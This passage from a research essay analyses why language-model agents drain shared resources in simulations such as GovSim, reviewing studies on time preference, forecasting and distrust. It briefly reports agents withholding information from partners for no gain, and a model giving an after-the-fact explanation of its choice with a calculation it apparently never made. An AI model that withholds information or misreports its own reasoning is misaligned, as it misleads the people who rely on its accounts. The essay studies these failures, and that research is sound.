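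Ten rounds would be a reasonable guess, since the games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) last exactly that long. Some of the models in those games cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, which is why an experimenter might want to hide the end. But hiding the end changes the benchmark for rational play. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had judged cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against the rational strategy for a game with a known last round, even though the prompts gave no information about when the game would end. Cooperation can also be rational if players think the game is likely enough to continue.

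A middle option is to tell agents the probability that the game will continue. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tell their agents that there is a 99% chance of another round, which implies about 100 rounds on average. If the models believe this and use it, 0.99 is one factor in the as-if discount factor, and the researcher can divide it out.

The energy agents do not see past rounds either. Each decision starts from a fresh prompt that shows the present state of the reserve, the expected inflow and the household's own readings. An agent in round 12 does not know that the reserve once stood at 30 kWh. It therefore cannot notice the decline, learn from experience how the reserve regrows, or tell whether the others have been holding back. Nothing in the run directly corrects its expectations of the others.

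A record of past rounds would fill this gap, but it might also change behaviour for other reasons. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the same models at successive stages of training, in games without a regrowing stock. Showing agents the last forty rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, about 8 in models trained on example answers, and 11 in models further trained on preferences or rewards. If energy agents drained the reserve faster after seeing a record, we would not know whether they had learned something about their partners or were showing a general tendency to cooperate less when given a longer history.

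### Playing against copies

All four households run on the same model, so when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replace an agent, they also replace its partners. They never observe how one agent would act among partners who behave differently.

Self-play also makes distrust self-fulfilling. If a model expects the other households to request everything they lack, its copies expect the same and do so, which means the model has judged its partners correctly. The open-access benchmark does not rule this out at γ = 0.95, because the search found one stable outcome in which everyone conserves but did not show that it is the only one. Patient households might also settle into a stable outcome in which everyone drains the reserve because everyone else does. They would then be failing to coordinate despite having accurate beliefs and a high γ.

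The prompt states that all four households have the same role, but not that the same model runs them. An energy agent's expectations of its partners may depend on who it takes them to be, but the energy study did not examine this. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) studied a game in which two players contribute points to a pool that grows and is then split equally. They told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or that it faced itself. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 fewer points out of 10 per round if the prompt named GPT-4o as its opponent. The difference shrank to about 0.5 after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons, so the effect is fragile.

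### The warning in the prompt

Every agent's prompt includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily "lowers its future capacity for everyone, including you". An agent that ignores this warning might therefore seem more likely to be impatient than uninformed.

However, the prompt's description of regrowth, "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", is misleading. It is true only above half capacity. The runs start at half capacity, and below that level inflow shrinks as the reserve empties. At ρ = 1.2 and full health, the reserve gains 9.17 kWh a day when it holds 30 kWh, 6.9 when it holds 15 and 2.8 when it holds 5. An agent that believed the description would expect inflow to grow as the reserve emptied, and might conclude that heavy use speeds up recovery. Each prompt includes the expected inflow for that round, but an agent without a memory cannot see that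 the figure is falling.

The prompt also only partly specifies the agent's values. It instructs the household to limit both grid purchases and switching off, but doesn't give the number of kilowatt-hours of one that are worth a kilowatt-hour of the other. The benchmarks assume a ratio of two to one. An agent that dislikes switching off more than this will save less energy for the reserve, and its dislike will look like impatience in the comparison.

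Finally, the benchmark households can follow only constant policies. Each one contributes a fixed fraction of its surplus, switches off a fixed fraction of its flexible demand and requests a fixed fraction of its remaining need, however low the reserve falls. A language-model agent can start with large requests and cut back later. An optimiser free to do the same might run the reserve down at a higher or lower γ than one limited to constant policies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and add that other scoring assumptions could change the comparison.

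### More reasoning

The high-effort condition seems at first to test foresight, since more thinking should help if agents drain the reserve because they haven't thought far enough ahead. At ρ = 1.2, high effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, far more than chance would explain. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was statistically significant.

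Gemini's failure at low reasoning effort was not a fixed limit of the model, since it could do much better with the same prompt and the same reserve. If extra reasoning doesn't change a model's values, the improvement must have come from better forecasts, different expectations about the other households, or more consistent action on forecasts it already had. But extra reasoning may also change the model's values, because the prompt mentions "later rounds" and a model that reasons for longer may take that phrase more seriously. All four copies reasoned more at once, so each Gemini agent also had more careful partners.

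The results for GPT and Grok are not evidence that these models foresaw the harm and did not care. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons, and the extra reasoning may have gone into checking that night's calculations. The limit on output length also doubled for GPT and Gemini but stayed the same for Grok, so the treatment differed between models. The agents gave a short justification with each action but did not forecast the reserve, so the study did not directly measure whether their foresight improved.

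Reasoning can also reduce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often kept their money in a public goods game in which most other models contributed. A model that reasons more may better predict that the reserve will run out, but it may also realise that it can let the other households save. The group's gap measures only the net effect of these two changes.

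### Other causes inferred from group outcomes

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, draws a firmer conclusion from a similar simulation. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to that limit. When all four had equal power, five of the six main models kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run. When one agent, the "king", moved last and could take everything that remained, only GPT-4o did so. On separate test questions, the models calculated regrowth almost perfectly and preferred a sustainable plan to an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of cases. Across the six models, the king's share of the remaining pool correlated strongly with how soon the pool collapsed (r = −0.93). Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapses.

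The correlation is not surprising, since a king who takes nearly everything ends the game almost by definition. It shows which agent emptied the pool, but not why. The design removes two of the uncertainties in the energy study, because the agents see how many rounds remain and the king sees what the others have taken before it chooses. Suppose the other three take a sustainable $15 each. Under Borah's payoff formula, the king earns 20 points a round if it also takes $15, and 25 points once if it takes the remaining $75. A self-interested king who expected the others to keep taking $15 would prefer to take the $75 only if its γ were below about 0.2.

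It is hard to believe that a model is so impatient, especially one that picks the sustainable plan when asked. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable extraction correctly, but its kings still destroyed the pool within two rounds. The kings may have failed to apply in the game what the model could work out in a test. That would still be a failure of reasoning, but a different kind from the one Borah tested for.

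In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) fitted simple programs to groups of language-model agents. Twenty copies of gpt-5-mini ran industries and armies that wore down a shared biosphere, and the prompt falsely told the agents that they could regrow it. The programs had fixed preferences for production and attack. For each model run, the researchers kept the 1% of program runs that matched it most closely in resources and attacks. The selected runs reproduced the broad trends but not the effects of changing the prompt, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the match. Programs that forecast nothing produced similar totals to the agents, even though the agents had been given a false forecast.

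In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied a task in which helping others carries no penalty and agents are told to maximise group revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. These scores alone do not show whether o3 was unable to do the task or unwilling to share, so the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication to separate the two. They found that several capable models withheld information, although this gained the models nothing.

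## Ablation experiments: supplying or removing one part of the problem

The households that drained the energy reserve had to forecast the stock, guess what their partners would do and weigh later losses, all in the same decision. In an ablation experiment, the experimenter removes one of these tasks or gives the agent the answer to it, then checks whether the agent still overuses the resource.

For a shared stock, the experimenter can give the agent a correct forecast of how each catch would affect the stock, tell it how much the other agents will take, or remove those agents.

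Removing the other fishers removes any reason for distrust, but it also makes the remaining fisher bear the whole loss from overfishing. Suppose each of the three fishers has the 100-ton lake to itself. It can then take 50 tons every month, and each extra ton it takes now reduces next month's catch by 2 tons. The refill fisher takes all 100 tons because it expects the lake to refill, and it never catches anything again. The distrustful fisher takes 50 because it has no partners to distrust. The impatient fisher also takes 50, although it is no more patient than before. At γ = 0.8, the 2 tons it would lose next month are worth 1.6 tons now, more than the ton it would gain. It overfished in the group because most of the loss fell on the other four.

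If an agent keeps overusing a resource when it no longer has to share it, the agent probably forecasts poorly, fails to act on its forecast, or has a discount factor below 0.5. If the overuse stops when the agent has the resource to itself, the cause may have been either distrust of the other users or moderate impatience combined with indifference to them.

An experimenter could remove only the uncertainty about partners by replacing the other four fishers with simple programs and telling the agent their rule, such as taking a tenth of the lake's fish each month. The agent would then know what its partners would do but would still bear only a fifth of the loss. This would lead the distrustful fisher to hold back, but not the impatient one.

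### People alone with a stock

Researchers ran experiments of this kind on people long before language models existed. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) removed competition between fishers, which economists usually blame for overfishing. He asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to each manage a simulated, previously unfished stock to which they had exclusive rights. They still built up 60% too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to an average of 15% below its best level. Moxnes thought the likely explanation was "misperception of feedback", meaning that people misjudge how a system will respond to their actions.

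Impatience is harder to rule out than rivalry, but Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, came close to doing so. Each of their 121 subjects made up to 100 withdrawals from a private stock of 1,000 units, which regrew fastest at half its full size. The best plan was to take 500 units at once, 375 in each later round and everything in the last, for a total of 38,125. Subjects received their money at the end of the session, in proportion to how close they came to that total, so a unit taken in round 1 earned no more money, and no sooner, than a unit taken in round 90. The instructions did not mention fish, in case subjects felt pity for them.

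About half the subjects had an on-screen calculator that showed the next stock for any withdrawal they were considering. Separately, about half saw the exact size of the stock, while the others saw a figure that could be 25% too high or too low. The worse the information, the more the subjects lost, and knowing how the stock grew helped more than knowing its exact size. Since neither time weight nor rivals could explain these losses, they are good evidence that poor forecasts alone can make people manage a resource badly.

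Some of the errors led to underuse. Hey and colleagues found that 17% of subjects took very little, possibly because they assumed that a larger stock always grows faster. A language-model agent with weak foresight might also be too cautious, and a researcher who looked only for overuse would miss this error.

Moxnes came closest to a pure forecast ablation in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*. He asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas for a Norwegian county where the herds had already overgrazed the lichen. There were again no rivals, and all 48 erred towards overuse. Half received exact figures for how much lichen regrows at each stock level. This group earned an average of 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the others. The best policy would have earned 1,184 million.

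The figures nearly tripled the average income, so a missing forecast explains part of the overuse. But subjects who had the figures still lost more than half of what they could have earned. Moxnes thought most subjects pictured the system as static, although the lichen changed over time. The better subjects raised or lowered the quota as the lichen grew or shrank, with a delay of about a year and a half, and seemed to use the figures only to adjust a number they already had in mind. Another treatment explained the structure of the system without giving the figures, and had no significant effect.

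So an agent that ignores a correct forecast may still care about the future but not know how to turn the forecast into a decision. Presenting the information in a different form can help. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* reports a replication of a later reindeer experiment by Moxnes, with an interactive model of lichen growth added to the instructions. The results suggest that this addition reduced people's misperceptions from the first trial onward. A language-model agent could get similar help from a tool that simulates the stock several years ahead under any policy the agent proposes.

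### GovSim with and without conversation

Besides the lake, GovSim has a scenario in which shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on a shared pasture, and another in which factory owners decide how much to produce, with each pallet polluting 1% of a river's water. The grass and clean water double each month, as the fish do. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, with its agents keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Claude-3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most models never did. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

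Results differed greatly between scenarios, which the averages don't show. GPT-4-turbo's agents preserved the lake in every run and the pasture in none. Claude-3 Opus's agents preserved the pasture in four runs out of five but, as factory owners, ruined the river in the first month of every run. The three resources follow the same mathematics, so a stable discount factor cannot explain these differences. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because the agent has to keep track of two quantities, such as sheep and grass. That suggests poor prediction is the cause, though the models may also have read more warnings about overfishing than about overgrazing.

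Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly talks for four of the more successful models to test how much the talks mattered. The share of decisions that exceeded the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points, from roughly a quarter to nearly half. But the resource lasted only about a month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's agents almost never overfished with the talks and overfished in 32% of their decisions without them. The fish stock lasted all twelve months either way. Qwen-110B's fishers and shepherds lasted longer without the talks.

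Stopping the agents from talking removes more than their information about one another's plans, because they also use conversation to predict how the fish stock will change. In one conversation between GPT-4 agents, a fisherman adds up the month's catches, calculates that the lake will return to 100 tons and proposes a collective limit. Another then suggests 40 tons. A partner who hears this gets a forecast of the lake, a hint about what the others intend and the beginnings of an agreement, all of which are lost when the agents can't talk.

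An experimenter could restore these one at a time. If agents could only announce their intended catches, they would learn about one another's plans but not about the lake. If they could only exchange forecasts of the stock, they would learn about the lake but have to guess how much the others intended to catch.

### What the skill tests measured

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they cannot work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. They support this with four tests of 150 problems each. For each test, they compared the models' scores with how long their agents survived in GovSim. The table gives R², the share of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line fit to the scores.

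| Test | What the model had to answer (fishery version) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | How many fish there will be next month if everyone catches a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How much it would catch this month | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with assumption | The most each fisherman can catch without shrinking the stock, assuming that all catch the same | 0.76 |
| Threshold, from beliefs | The same, without the assumption | 0.82 |

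The highest figure, 0.92, is the least useful for finding the cause, because the sustainable-action question measures the behaviour that needs explaining. The question is GovSim's own fishing decision, in almost the same words that the agents read in the first month. A model that overfishes on the test will overfish in the simulation, and for most models the simulation ended after that first month.

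Piatti and colleagues describe this as a choice made in isolation, and report that models took the sustainable action at most 30% of the time. That figure averages the three scenarios, and GPT-4 reached 66% in the fishery scenario. However, the instructions still describe four other fishermen, so a model that distrusts them has the same reason to overfish as it would in the game. To test the choice in isolation, the experimenter would have to remove the other four from the instructions.

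The fourth test has a similar problem. Piatti and colleagues say that it requires a belief about the other agents, but the model only has to give the maximum that "each fisherman" can catch, and that wording already suggests equal catches. A model that predicted its partners would take all the fish could still get every answer right, because it never has to report that prediction.

The dynamics test and the two threshold tests measure part of consequence prediction, but the correlations are across models that differ in size, training and general ability. A stronger model will usually be better at arithmetic, negotiating and following through on a plan, so arithmetic scores would correlate with longer survival even if arithmetic had no effect on it. None of the tests measures time weight. Piatti and colleagues could have measured it by offering each model a choice between 10 tons of fish now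 and 12 tons guaranteed in six months, which requires no forecast. Without such a test, we can't tell whether patience would have predicted survival just as well.

The results for individual models also fit the conclusion badly. Llama-3-70B answered at least 97% of the equal-catch threshold questions correctly in every scenario, about as well as Claude-3 Opus. But Claude's agents survived for 6.9 months on average, while Llama's exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. Llama-3-70B stayed within the sustainable limit at most 4% of the time when it had to name its own catch.

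Llama's agents therefore overfished for some reason other than an inability to calculate the limit. They may not have tried to calculate it, may have calculated it but expected the others to ignore it, or may have given little weight to the later harm. Poor prediction is also possible, since the model answered only 16% of the questions about the fishery's dynamics correctly. It could calculate how much to take without reliably predicting what would happen if it took a different amount.

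### One sentence in the agent's memory

Piatti and colleagues then tried to make the consequences of overuse more obvious through "universalization", which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each fisherman's memory saying that if everyone fished more than a certain number of tons, the lake would hold fewer fish next month. The program filled in the number, which is 10 when the lake is full.

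The sentence lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units. Llama-3-70B went from surviving one month to surviving twelve in every run on the lake and the river, but still lasted only one month on the pasture. Claude-3 Haiku also went from one month to twelve on the lake.

Since Llama-3-70B could already calculate the threshold, the sentence gave it little information that it could not have worked out. Perhaps the model needed the fact stated when it chose. That would support the explanation Piatti and colleagues give, although the model would have failed to use a skill rather than lacked it. The sentence also covers only the next month, so it describes no long-term effect.

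But the sentence also contains a number that an agent can copy without understanding it. It describes everyone acting alike, which may make an agent expect restraint from its partners. It may also act as a moral cue, or as an instruction not to let the lake shrink.

GPT-4o's results help narrow this down. Its fishermen had been too cautious, catching about 71 tons each over the year out of a possible 120. With the sentence, they caught about 117. A plain appeal for restraint should not have made them fish more, so they must have used the number, either to correct their forecast of what the lake could bear or as a recommended catch. In the same scenario, the agents of one GPT-4 model ended every run with exactly 120 tons each, the total they would reach if they all took 10 tons every month.

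Experiments on people also show that the effect of advice depends on more than the facts it contains. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes (2009) gave people near-optimal advice on managing a complex system, alongside "populist" advice that reflected common mistakes. The good advice had only a modest effect, but it worked better when an "activist" made strong claims than when a "systems analyst" explained the stocks and flows. *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) reports that expert advice improved resource management, but that most of the improvement disappeared when misleading advice competed with it.

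A language-model agent may be even more sensitive to wording, because it receives the facts, the advice and its instructions in a single prompt, often with nothing separating them.

### Taking the sentence apart

An experimenter could test the parts of the universalization sentence separately. In the table, the lake is full and the agent's four partners are programs that each take 10 tons. This keeps the partners' behaviour fixed, whereas in GovSim every agent received the sentence. The agent knows the ordinary rules of the lake but not how the programs work.

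| Text added to the prompt | What it supplies | A result worth looking for |
|---|---|---|
| "The lake is 10 kilometres from the village." | The number 10, with no meaning for fishing | A catch of 10 tons would suggest copying |
| "If 60 tons leave the lake this month, it will hold 80 next month." | A forecast | A lower catch would suggest that the agent lacked this forecast |
| "The other four will take 40 tons in total." | The partners' conduct | A lower catch would suggest earlier distrust |
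| "Before you choose, ask what would happen if everyone did the same." | The moral question, without the answer | A lower catch would suggest that the agent could supply the rest itself |
| The original sentence, with 16 in place of 10 | A true statement with an unhelpful number | A catch of 16 tons would suggest obedience to the number |
| The original sentence, plus "Nobody will fish here after this month." | A forecast that no longer matters for income | A catch of 10 tons would suggest a rule, or concern for the lake itself |

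The 16-ton version involves no deception, because the lake will shrink if everyone takes more than 16 tons. It will also shrink if everyone takes 12, so an agent that uses the sentence to improve its own forecast has no reason to settle on 16. Llama-3-70B would be a good subject, because it can calculate the real limit when asked.

The last version tests whether the agent treats the sentence as a forecast or a command. A fisher that cares only about its income should take as much as it can in the final month, whatever happens to the lake afterwards. If it still takes exactly 10 tons, it is probably treating the sentence as a command. Alternatively, it might care about the fish, which the experimenter could check by moving the agent to a scenario with nothing alive in it.

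Each result would need to be compared with the effect of adding a neutral sentence of similar length, since any addition to a prompt can slightly shift a model's choices. The moral question is the hardest to interpret because it could affect more than valuation. It could lead the agent to give more weight to others, but answering it also requires a forecast, and an agent that had never considered regrowth might do so for the first time. Asking the agent to predict next month's stock with and without the moral question would show whether the question changed its forecast.

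### Newer models in an easier game

In the equal-power version of Borah's shared-pool game, five of the six main models kept the pool going in every run, although the agents could not talk to one another. This looks like great progress since GovSim, but the reasoning models did not consistently do better than the others. The five successful models were GPT-5, the reasoning model o3, and three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. The sixth, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, and it kept the pool going in only two of five runs.

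The game's payoff rules probably explain much of the improvement. In GovSim, an agent that doubles its catch doubles its income for the month. In Borah's game, agents also earn points from whatever remains in the pool. If an agent takes $30 instead of $15 while the others take $15 each, its payoff for the round rises only from 20 points to 21.25, so even a very impatient agent has little to gain from taking more.

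Models that scored higher on Borah's separate questions about sustainable extraction tended to survive longer in the equal-power version (R² = 0.55), as in GovSim. With six models, the result was not statistically significant, and all the variation in survival came from o4-mini, the only model that did not survive the full twelve rounds.

The problem still occurs in some newer models, since those in the energy study drained their reserve as soon as it could not meet their full demand. To compare newer and older models properly, researchers would have to run the newer ones through GovSim with its original payoffs and prompts.

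### Changing how much the future counts

The ablations so far were meant to leave the agent's values unchanged. In GovSim's newcomer experiment, Piatti and colleagues changed them deliberately. They made the newcomer selfish and told it that it did not care whether the lake had any fish in the future. They also told the four established agents to care about their village, so the instructions pushed the agents' values in opposite directions. Across the three scenarios, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

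In the fishery, though, the group survived in every run. In one conversation, a newcomer that had taken 40 tons answered the others' complaints by offering to discuss "a more balanced strategy". An agent that gave the future no weight might still say this to avoid retaliation. But the newcomer may also have drifted from its instruction during the conversation, so an experimenter cannot assume that a prompt fixes an agent's values for the whole game.

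In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents care more about the future. They used a twelve-item psychology questionnaire that measures how much people consider the later results of their actions. Five items describe a long-term thinker and seven a short-term one. Some agents received the long-term items in their prompts, some the short-term items, and others were told only to earn as much as possible.

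In the main experiment, two agents picked apples from two patches. At each step, a patch's chance of regrowing an apple equaled the share of its apples still there, so a bare patch never recovered. The agents whose only goal was to earn stripped the patches early, and those with the short-term items picked even more greedily. Those with the long-term items waited when apples ran low, or went to check the other patch.

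The questionnaire mixes values with forecasts, so its items may have changed the agents' time weight, their predictions, or both. One long-term item describes acting for the sake of "outcomes that may not result for many years", which fits a change in time weight. But one of the short-term items ends with "figuring the future will take care of itself", which is a prediction, and nearly the same one that the refill fisher makes.

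A second result somewhat supports the time-weight interpretation. All the agents also received general guidance, which Nguyen and colleagues call a "basic rationale", partly to prevent moves with irreversible effects. When Qwen-2.5-72B ran the agents, this guidance raised the long-term pair's joint reward by about 44 points and made the apples last 10 steps longer. It barely changed the other pairs' rewards. We would expect this if the guidance improved the agents' forecasts and the long-term items gave them a reason to act on those forecasts, because a warning about later harm would not change the behavior of an agent that gives later harm no weight. With Llama-3.1-70B, the long-term pair again gained the most reward, but its apples lasted only 0.3 steps longer. The guidance seems to have helped that pair pick more apples but did little to preserve the patches.

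Nguyen and colleagues also built agents without the questionnaire in their prompts. They compared the model's internal activations when it read long-term and short-term items, then pushed the activations in the long-term direction while the agent played. A stronger push made the apples last longer, but beyond a certain strength, agents left apples they could safely have picked, and longer survival stopped bringing more reward. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a gap between considering the future and making strategic decisions.

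Better foresight would not produce this behaviour, because the agent would know which apples were safe to take. Greater patience would not either, since a patient agent with a correct forecast has no reason to waste an apple. The push may instead have made the agent generally reluctant to take things. This would look like concern for the future unless the agent was tested on a resource that needed no protection.

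The strength of the effect also depended on how the researchers found the long-term direction. In trials similar to GovSim, the direction from the questionnaire kept the resource going for 7 to 10 rounds, depending on the scenario, while one from a single pair of statements about preferring long-term or short-term benefits kept it going for only 2 to 4. The single pair expresses time preference more purely, so the questionnaire may have conveyed something besides patience. The questionnaire may also just have given a more reliable direction because it contains more examples.

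Nguyen and colleagues could separate these possibilities by adding a forecast ablation, in which every agent receives a prediction of how many apples each plan would leave after ten steps. If the long-term agents still picked fewer apples than the others, better forecasts would be unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers could then test for a general reluctance to pick apples by using a patch that regrows at the same rate however many apples remain, because neither patience nor foresight gives an agent a reason to hold back there.

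## Counterfactual probes: changing one fact about the delay, the harm or the partner

In a counterfactual probe, the experimenter gives an agent two situations that differ in only one fact, such as how a patch of apples regrows, and compares the agent's choices. Unlike an ablation, a probe doesn't remove any part of the problem the agent has to solve.

Suppose a fishing agent reads that a catch of 20 tons will make a nearby village lose 40 tons of fish, next month in one version and a year from now in the other. An agent that takes 10 tons in the first version and 20 in the second is responding to the delay.

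If the agent takes 20 tons in both versions, its response is flat, for at least three possible reasons. It may not have noticed the date. It may have noticed the date, or the village, without seeing that either was relevant to its catch. Or it may have understood everything and given the village no weight, so the date could not affect its choice. An agent that takes 10 tons in both versions also has a flat response, but it may simply be patient.

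To narrow this down, the experimenter can ask the agent when the village will lose its fish, which tests whether it can find the fact in the text. They can also ask what a catch of 20 tons would do to the village, which tests whether it can connect the catch to the loss. If it answers both correctly, they can make the harm larger or the extra catch smaller until the choice changes. An agent that still takes 20 tons when the extra fish are worth almost nothing probably isn't counting the harm. Correct answers show only that the agent could have used the fact when choosing its catch; it may not have done so.

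### Twenty cents, sooner or later

Economists usually test the effect of delay by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They state the amounts and dates, so the agent only has to trust that the money will arrive.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve language models a list of eight such choices. The later reward was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner one came in one week and fell from 20 cents in question 1 to 13 cents in question 8. Each model had to return only the number of the question at which it would first switch to waiting.

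This test would identify the impatient fisher. At a monthly discount factor of 0.8, a three-week delay multiplies a reward's value by about 0.86, so the delayed 20 cents is worth about 17.1 cents. The impatient fisher therefore starts waiting at question 4, where the sooner reward is 17 cents. The refill fisher and the distrustful fisher would both wait from question 2, as long as the distrustful one trusts whoever is paying.

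The scale can't distinguish an agent that doesn't discount at all from one that discounts heavily. Mazyaki and colleagues convert the answers into discount factors for the three-week wait, and the highest they can record is 0.95. At that rate, a dollar received in a year is worth about 41 cents today.

Mazyaki and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far a prompt could shift a model's answer. They told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then subtracted its average discount factor under the present-oriented instruction from its average under the future-oriented one. The lowest factor on their scale is 0.62, so the largest possible shift is 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, regardless of the prompt. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

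GPT-4o's answers showed less patience when it was asked to care more about the future. The answer format is a more likely explanation than a real drop in concern for the future. A model has to summarize eight choices in one number, and it could easily reverse the scale because a lower number means more patience. The two models that responded well both reason before they answer, so they could work through the list first.

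A large shift shows that a model can turn an instruction about time into a different choice, but it doesn't measure the model's patience. Such a model may have no settled discount factor. If so, developers could make it more patient by adding a sentence to its prompt, and anyone else who writes part of the prompt could make it less patient in the same way.

Other prompts changed more than the weight given to later rewards. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini took money sooner when asked to imagine living through a national disaster with scarce resources. Mazyaki and colleagues compare this to human present bias under stress, but even a perfectly patient agent in a disaster might doubt that a payment four weeks away will come, or might need the money more this week.

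### When a fitted rate means something

With only one pair of dates, Mazyaki and colleagues could not check whether a longer wait required a larger reward, which is the least that discounting implies. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the dates as well as the amounts. Their later payments arrived between one week and six months from the present, and the sooner ones usually arrived today. They then fitted

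P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · d + b₂ · r)

where d is the extra delay, r is the premium for waiting as a share of the sooner sum, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model discounts the future, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive. To keep the model equally willing to wait, the premium then has to rise with the delay.

Most of the models did not follow this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fit implied that a longer wait required a smaller premium. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, which required a larger premium for longer waits with or without reasoning first, although reasoning changed the size of the increase. All the models were open-weight and had 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may do better.

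When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum. It did not weigh money against time in such an orderly way, so its inconsistency over delays was not due to a general difficulty in comparing numbers.

Part of the pattern may reflect patience rather than neglect. Every later payment in the experiment was larger than the sooner one, so a perfectly patient agent would always wait. Its choices would show no effect of delay, and a surface fitted to its occasional mistakes could slope in either direction. This is plausible because Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise money unless told otherwise. But patience can't explain the choices of a model that often takes the sooner payment.

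A researcher who skipped these checks could still fit a discount factor to any of the models, because the calculation always returns a number. Suppose a model ignores the length of the delay and waits whenever waiting pays at least 20% more. Its choices imply a monthly discount factor of 0.46 if the experimenter uses a delay of one week, and 0.97 if the delay is six months. In the lake, an agent with a factor of 0.46 overfishes and one with a factor of 0.97 conserves, even though both numbers come from the same rule, which involves no discounting.

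*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, builds a stricter check into a job-search task. Each day, an unemployed agent either accepts a permanent job at the offered wage or collects its benefit and waits for another offer. A patient agent holds out for a higher wage, so researchers can infer its discount factor from the lowest wage it accepts. The prompt also states the chance that the agent dies in any period, which the researchers can divide out of the result.

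Cook and colleagues first test whether any discount factor could explain the choices. The agent should accept every wage above some threshold and reject every wage below it, and should never accept a wage lower than its benefit. A job at such a wage pays less than the benefit today and on every later day, so no discount factor can justify taking it. Nearly all the models sometimes took one. Larger models did so less often, but the reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 did so more often than the ordinary version. Cook and colleagues conclude that choices in this task were harder to reconcile with stable preferences than choices in a simple game of dividing money.

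A fitted discount rate is meaningful if the model chooses the later payment more often as the premium grows and less often as the delay grows, if its choices stay the same when the options are reordered, and if different waits and sums give about the same rate. Even then, the rate describes only choices about money, so it should also predict how the model fishes a shared lake before anyone uses it to explain overfishing.

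### Borrowed impatience

A model could pass all these checks without being impatient. The psychology and economics literature contains many questions about choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, along with reports of how people answer them. A model trained on that literature may match the question to those examples and give the typical human answer.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain their answers. DeepSeek had chosen question 7, which implies a monthly discount factor between about 0.60 and 0.66. When pressed, DeepSeek replied, "I simulated what a likely human response would be." It cited research on human discounting and said it had aimed for an answer people would find believable. Qwen and Gemini gave similar accounts.

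These explanations are weak evidence. The models produced them after the choice, and a model may describe itself as a simulator of people because it has learned to talk about itself that way. DeepSeek's account also describes calculating an increase of about 30% from 14 cents to 20, but the increase is 43%, so the calculation may never have happened.

However, the answers support the same conclusion. When given the question again, DeepSeek chose question 5, which implies a monthly factor between about 0.72 and 0.79. This range doesn't overlap with the one implied by its earlier answer. DeepSeek's output described both answers as within the normal human range. We would expect roughly this pattern from a model that draws a plausible person each time, though a model with noisy preferences of its own could also produce it.

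If the model always imitated impatient people, it would empty a lake just as an impatient agent would, so the distinction would hardly matter in practice. But it may imitate them only when it recognises a textbook question. It might then discount future amounts heavily when they are in cents but not at all when they are in tons of fish.

An experimenter can test for imitation by changing the character the model is told to play. Mazyaki and colleagues used some prompts that told the model to forget it was an AI and act as a human, and others that told it to act as an AI agent. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini made future-oriented choices when acting as AI agents. If the fitted discount rate changes with the character, it at least partly reflects the character being played. The experimenter can also disguise the question, for instance as a choice between two maintenance schedules for a machine,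 so that it doesn't resemble one from a psychology paper.

Researchers have also looked for time preference in models' internal activations, where a remembered answer and a real trade-off might look different.

### An animal in front of the tractor

Time weight cannot explain why an agent neglects an immediate harm, because γ⁰ is 1 for any γ. An immediate harm is therefore a useful baseline for a delayed one.

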